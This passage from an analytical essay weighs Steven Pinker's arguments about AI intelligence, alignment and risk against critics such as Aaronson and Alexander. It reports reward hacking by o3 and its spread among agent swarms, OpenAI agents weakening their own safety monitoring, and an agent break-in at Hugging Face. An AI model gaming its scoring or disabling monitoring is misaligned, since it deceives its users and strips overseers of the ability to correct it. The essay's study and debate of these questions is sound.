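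Pinker answered in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, calling g "completely irrelevant to AI". He argued that it summarises differences among people and probably reflects the overall fitness of their brains, much as a total pentathlon score reflects an athlete's general condition. Good swimmers may also be good fencers, but this doesn't explain how muscles work, and nobody can design a superathlete by extending the scale. He noted that simple programs had been better than people at recalling strings of digits since the 1970s but had come no closer to curing cancer.

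He also compared superintelligence to the powers of Superman, arguing that engineers can build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but that no single "superpower" lies behind them. Aaronson answered with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who asks why anyone would expect one device to play music, send messages, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. Each job was indeed hard, but a general-purpose computer can do them all. The example is awkward for Pinker because Turing's proof that one device can run any program is part of the theory he defends.

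### The exchange with Scott Alexander

The argument resumed on 20 September 2026, when Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in an open letter, saying that formal debates are a spectator sport and reward clever put-downs. He apologised for any offence and restated his view that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that observation and experiment limit what it can know.

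In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says that his own argument needs no theory of intelligence. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He recalls that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. GPT-4 could, and an OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason to expect this just below the human level.

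He is less fair about Pinker's forecasts, suggesting that at each stage Pinker thought further improvement implausible. When asked in 2022 whether each larger model would avoid the blunders of the last, Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and in 2023 he said that the systems would improve, though probably not exponentially. But Pinker also said in 2022 that even if a larger model avoided the blunders, this would not show that it was approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is", so the evidence under debate could not count against his view.

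Alexander then discusses g, the general factor of intelligence. Researchers have found general factors in the abilities of rats and in comparisons among primate species, and he says that successive generations of AI models show a similar pattern. Models that translate better also write better sonnets and forecast political events better, often without specific training in those skills.

Studies of AI test scores partly support him. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. The result predates today's models, and many entries on such leaderboards are closely related, which may strengthen the pattern. The commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* doubts that AI systems have a g factor,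 apart from the amount of computation that goes into them, and argues that humans have one largely because they share roughly the same architecture.

But computation is a large exception. Pinker wrote in 2022 that g is like horsepower, a meaningful measure that doesn't explain how a car moves. He is right that a general factor isn't a mechanism, but wrong to call it irrelevant to forecasting. Someone who knows that next year's car will have more horsepower can predict that it will probably go faster. Similarly, if more computation and data raise most scores together, developers can expect a larger model to improve at most tasks without knowing why the scores rise together.

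It still provides no single scale that ranks every possible mind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that without such a scale, the familiar graphs of exponential growth cannot be graphs of intelligence itself. A model can improve steadily at most tasks and still have very different strengths and weaknesses from a person's. Pinker returned to the subject in a long essay in November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary, gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism but deducts half a point because he needed fifty pages.

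### How his forecasts turned out

Pinker's forecasts were more cautious than his critics suggest, but most of them underestimated the pace of progress. In 2015 he wrote that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away", as it always had been. He meant this as a joke about forecasters, but taken literally it means between 2030 and 2040, so it is too early to call it wrong. He also called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and expected plenty of time to prepare. This was a reasonable description of the previous decades, but AI advanced faster in the next one.

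In 2019 Pinker wrote that AI succeeded only at tasks that required no stepwise, hierarchical or abstract reasoning, and that each system was an "idiot savant" with little ability to handle problems outside its training. This described the systems of the time fairly well, but he offered it as a reason to distrust the excitement about AI, and the limitation didn't last. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, requires long chains of abstract reasoning. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

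That result alone cannot settle whether AI has improved exponentially, which Pinker doubted in a 2023 interview, because a score capped at 100% cannot keep growing. Pinker also said in the interview that AI "will improve", but that would hardly have led anyone to expect so much so soon. He admitted at the time that his intuitions had failed him, since he would not have guessed that a system trained on statistical patterns could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump.

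His safest forecast, also from 2023, was that we would probably always have devices that beat people at some challenges and not at others. This is still true, but it would also be true if machines beat people at all tasks but one. It therefore gives little reassurance unless the remaining tasks are ones a machine would need in order to take control.

### Mathematics and proteins

Pinker's claim that knowledge has to wait for experiments should be tested separately, because it doesn't depend on how many mechanisms a mind has. If he is right, one would expect machines to progress fastest in mathematics, where they can check a proof by reasoning alone, correct mistakes and try again without waiting for anything in the physical world. The FrontierMath scores fit that expectation.

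Proteins are different, because whether a new one works depends on how real molecules behave. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed proteins to bind to particular targets, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a *Nature* news report, and laboratory tests were needed to identify them.

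Pinker is right that reasoning didn't replace the experiment, but an 11% success rate means fewer experiments are needed. If each design had an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time. Real designs for the same target may fail together, so the true figure could be lower. A protein that binds is also still a long way from a medicine, because clinical trials have to wait for human bodies to respond.

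The same work is mixed evidence on specialisation. Protein design is usually a job for specialised biology models, but general-purpose models did much of it with reasoning and code, which Pinker's picture of separate gadgets would not lead one to expect. Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

But some experiments are faster than clinical trials. A program trying to break into a computer can test each guess on that computer and often learn the result in seconds. Pinker's argument that the pace of the physical world limits AI is therefore a strong objection to the idea of a machine deducing a cure for cancer overnight, but a much weaker one to concerns about agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

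## Weighing conflicting goals, and machines that pursue one goal too far

A machine with no wish for power could still do great harm by taking its instructions too literally. The value alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want and not a faulty version of it. Pinker traces the worry to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener compared a learning machine to a genie, which is not obliged to decide as its owner would.

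Pinker's 2019 essay lists the usual examples. An AI system told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, because its goal doesn't include protecting the people who live there. One told to make paperclips, in a scenario Bostrom made famous, might turn everything within reach into paperclips, including our bodies. One told to maximise human happiness might put everybody on a dopamine drip. None of these systems has the goal of dominating anyone, so Pinker's point about alpha males doesn't apply to them.

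### Why Pinker calls the scenarios self-refuting

Pinker argues that scenarios in which a machine pursues one goal too far assume people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He says they also assume a machine that can rewire brains but wrecks the world through an elementary misunderstanding. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018, p. 300), he writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an add-on that engineers might forget to install. He says the same there about the ability to work out what a speaker means in context.

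In a reply to critics published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker adds that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, because no complex technology serves one goal regardless of all other consequences. Even his food processor has a safety guard, he says. He accuses Russell of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then pointing out that we must have safeguards.

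Pinker makes two independent claims, that a truly intelligent machine would not blunder in this way and that engineers would not let it.

### Side effects and the frame problem

The claim about machines goes back to *How the Mind Works* (pp. 14–15) and Dennett's robot, which fetches a battery by pulling out the wagon it sits on and brings out a time bomb on the same wagon. The robot lacked the intelligence to foresee this consequence; its motives were not the problem. A dam controller that flooded a town because it didn't work out where the water would go would be stupid in the same way. Pinker is right that a more intelligent controller would not make that mistake.

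The later robots in the story, which are still sorting through side effects when the bomb goes off, show why the frame problem is harder than it looks. A thinker has to consider the relevant consequences and ignore the rest, but relevance depends on the thinker's goals, which have to come from somewhere other than a solution to the frame problem. The bomb matters because the robot needs to keep itself and its battery intact. If its job were to carry explosives out of the building, taking the bomb out on the wagon would be the purpose of the trip. Similarly, the houses below the dam matter to a controller whose goals include the residents' welfare, or one that predicts they will complain and have it switched off, but not to one whose goals concern only the water level and that predicts no interference.

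### Two plans for a dam

In an example with invented numbers, a planner correctly predicts the results of two plans for controlling a water level. Plan A holds the level perfectly and scores 100, but it floods a town. Plan B lets the level drift a little and scores 90, without flooding anything. If the score depends on the level alone, the planner picks plan A. If the designers deduct 50 points for flooding, plan A scores 50 and the planner picks plan B, even though it knows the same facts and reasons equally well.

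Pinker's remark about conflicting goals is true of the planner that loses points for flooding, since it has two goals and balances them sensibly. When the score depends on the water level alone, the planner has only one goal and no conflict to resolve, and skill at balancing goals would not give it a second one.

The same is true of understanding a speaker. A planner could infer that the dam's operators want the town to stay dry, and store this as a fact about them. Because Pinker's theory separates beliefs from motives, this belief would change nothing unless the planner also had the goal of doing what the operators want. A fraudster, similarly, can understand exactly what his victims want without having the goal of giving it to them.

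Scott Aaronson noticed the tension in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, before he and Pinker debated scaling. He asks why great intelligence couldn't serve goals that look insane to us, if intelligence is a set of tools that can be completely separate from motivation. People have often used great intelligence for base or bizarre ends. Pinker could avoid the contradiction by saying only that a machine with our goals would weigh them well. But then someone has to give the machine our goals, which is the value alignment problem again.

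In 1997 he was more cautious about how easy that would be. *How the Mind Works* (p. 17) retells an episode from Michael Frayn's comic novel *The Tin Men*, in which an engineer tests the ethics of robots by putting them on a sinking raft. The robot Samaritan I throws itself overboard to save anything, even a load of lima beans. Its successor, Samaritan II, will sacrifice itself only for an organism at least as complicated as itself, so it measures its companion's skull before rolling into the water. Pinker concludes that being good takes a lot of machinery, and that the concept of goodness is itself slippery. Samaritan I has a kind motive but, like the paperclip machine, pursues its goal blindly.

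### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk has a similar inconsistency, because it shifts between two senses of intelligence. To show that a machine could escape human control, its defenders rely on general intelligence, the broad ability that people have more of than other animals. To show that the machine might care only about paperclips, they rely on the orthogonality thesis, which Müller and Cannon think is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. People can also ask whether an end is worth pursuing. A machine with general intelligence could presumably do the same, and might give up on paperclips. Without that ability, it would lack the general intelligence that was supposed to let it escape human control.

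This helps Pinker less than one might expect, because he himself defines intelligence instrumentally and agrees with Hume that reason cannot choose an end. To evaluate whether paperclips are worth making, a machine needs a standard, and on Hume's view that standard comes from the goals it already has. People reconsider their goals partly because they have many at once.

A machine can be dangerous without reflecting on its goals. For example, it could be better than people at breaking into computers without ever reflecting on why it does so. Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, though they don't think superintelligence would be the reason.

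### What models understand and what they do

Pinker's expectation that intelligent machines would understand what people mean has held up well. In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues gave language models and 1,907 people tests that psychologists use to measure how well someone understands other minds. GPT-4 matched or beat the people at recognising indirect requests, such as a remark that a room is hot, meant as a request to open a window. It did worse at recognising when a speaker had said something hurtful by accident. Newer models are far more capable, and the literal-minded genie is a poor description of them. One that had to plan for a reservoir would probably mention the danger of flooding without a reminder.

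But they don't reliably act on what they understand. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the work. When METR asked o3 whether the user had intended this, it said no.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments on how such cheating spreads, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

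Pinker could reply that these agents were responding sensibly, since an accepted cheat is some evidence that the person in charge doesn't mind. That may explain part of the effect, but cheating spread almost as readily when the teammate's cheat was rejected, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. The low rate of cheating among agents working alone is more encouraging for Pinker, because it suggests that training had given them some inclination to do the job properly, though one that was easy to override.

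Agents can also read too much into instructions. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that some agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

### Will engineers catch the mistakes?

Pinker also claims that engineers develop technology gradually, design it to satisfy many conditions, test it before use and keep adjusting it. As evidence, he reports in the 2019 essay that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers, who used accident statistics to write regulations and improve designs.

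The record is impressive and gives good reason to expect that companies will fix many faults in AI systems. But it doesn't depend on the computational theory of mind, and it comes from accidents that left enough survivors to record the deaths and change the rules. Engineers could learn from one car crash before the next, but they could not learn this way from a failure that put a system beyond correction, the kind the dam and paperclip scenarios are meant to illustrate.

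Aaronson raises a different objection, that people sometimes build dangerous things on purpose. Scientists invented nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. A dangerous AI would be harder to contain than a bomb because anyone with the code could copy it, and "it would only take one". Aaronson made this objection even though he didn't think AI was the most urgent threat at the time.

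Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, wrote a detailed critique of one section of the *Enlightenment Now* chapter. Torres accuses Pinker of misrepresenting ideas, cherry-picking data, misquoting sources and ignoring contrary evidence. For example, Torres disputes Pinker's account of the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail in January 2000 because many programs stored years as two digits. Pinker treats it as a false alarm and notes that countries that made no preparations had no trouble. Torres replies that a short *New York Times* article Pinker cites also says some of the concerns were legitimate.

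The charges about sources don't settle whether AI is dangerous, but the Y2K dispute shows a difficulty in Pinker's argument. He credits precautions with making factories and roads safe, but argues that the Y2K precautions were mostly unnecessary. Both claims can be true. But if good engineering is the reason to be calm about AI, then people who warn engineers about faults help make AI safe.

Pinker also argues in the 2019 essay that a power-hungry AI would remain an "impotent brain in a vat" unless people worked to give it control of the physical world. Judging by Robbins's satirical summary of his November 2026 essay, he still holds a version of this view and counts AI's reliance on human-built chips and electricity as insurance against apocalypse. Aaronson's review compares such reassurance to that of a mammoth who notices that the new hairless apes are clever but much smaller than it is.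 The mammoth would have been right for a long time. Companies have also quickly connected AI agents to the internet and to other people's computers, because an agent that can't act is not very useful.

In 2019 Pinker wrote that no AI program had made a move toward taking over the lab, but by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Publishing them is an example of the feedback that Pinker says makes technology safer, and the 19 cases are not evidence that the faults are beyond repair. But they count against his assumption that testing comes first and keeps untrustworthy systems away from anything important, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

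### The statement about Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, Pinker signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls the company "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

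The organiser was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the group objects in particular to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development.

Pinker's name comes first on the list of signers, but the statement gives no individual reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) names him as a signer and quotes two of the institute's founders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Tegmark mentions human extinction and Aguirre a threat to billions of lives, but neither man was speaking for Pinker.

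The statement doesn't mention extinction. It refers to AI escaping human control as something Anthropic warns about, so someone who doubts the warning could still sign to protest a company that issues it and races to build AI anyway. The other signers are unlikely to have agreed on a forecast, since they include Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

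Pinker didn't change his mind about extinction that week. Five days later he published a long reply to Alexander, with a subtitle about "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". In it he notes that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Robbins quotes Pinker dismissing such estimates as "moods with decimal points". On 27 November he disputed the extinction arguments again on a podcast. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced the episode by saying that Pinker thinks these arguments deserve much more scrutiny.

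Pinker most likely signed because he worries about what people and companies do with AI. His September letter to Alexander had already run under a line saying that the dangers of AI are real. Robbins reports that Pinker and Alexander both want regulation but not a ban, and that Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for harm. In 2019 Pinker argued that laws, norms and institutions determine whether a technology is safe, and he endorsed Wiener's remark that the danger comes "from what man makes of it". Criticising a company for weakening its safety pledges fits that view.

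It fits less well with his confidence that engineers will test and correct AI as they did cars and factories. If a leading developer is racing ahead while weakening its safeguards, as the statement alleges, then the safety culture he described in 2019 is not yet working at that company. Pinker could answer that public criticism is how such a culture enforces its standards. That is reasonable, but it makes AI safety depend on whether the criticism succeeds.
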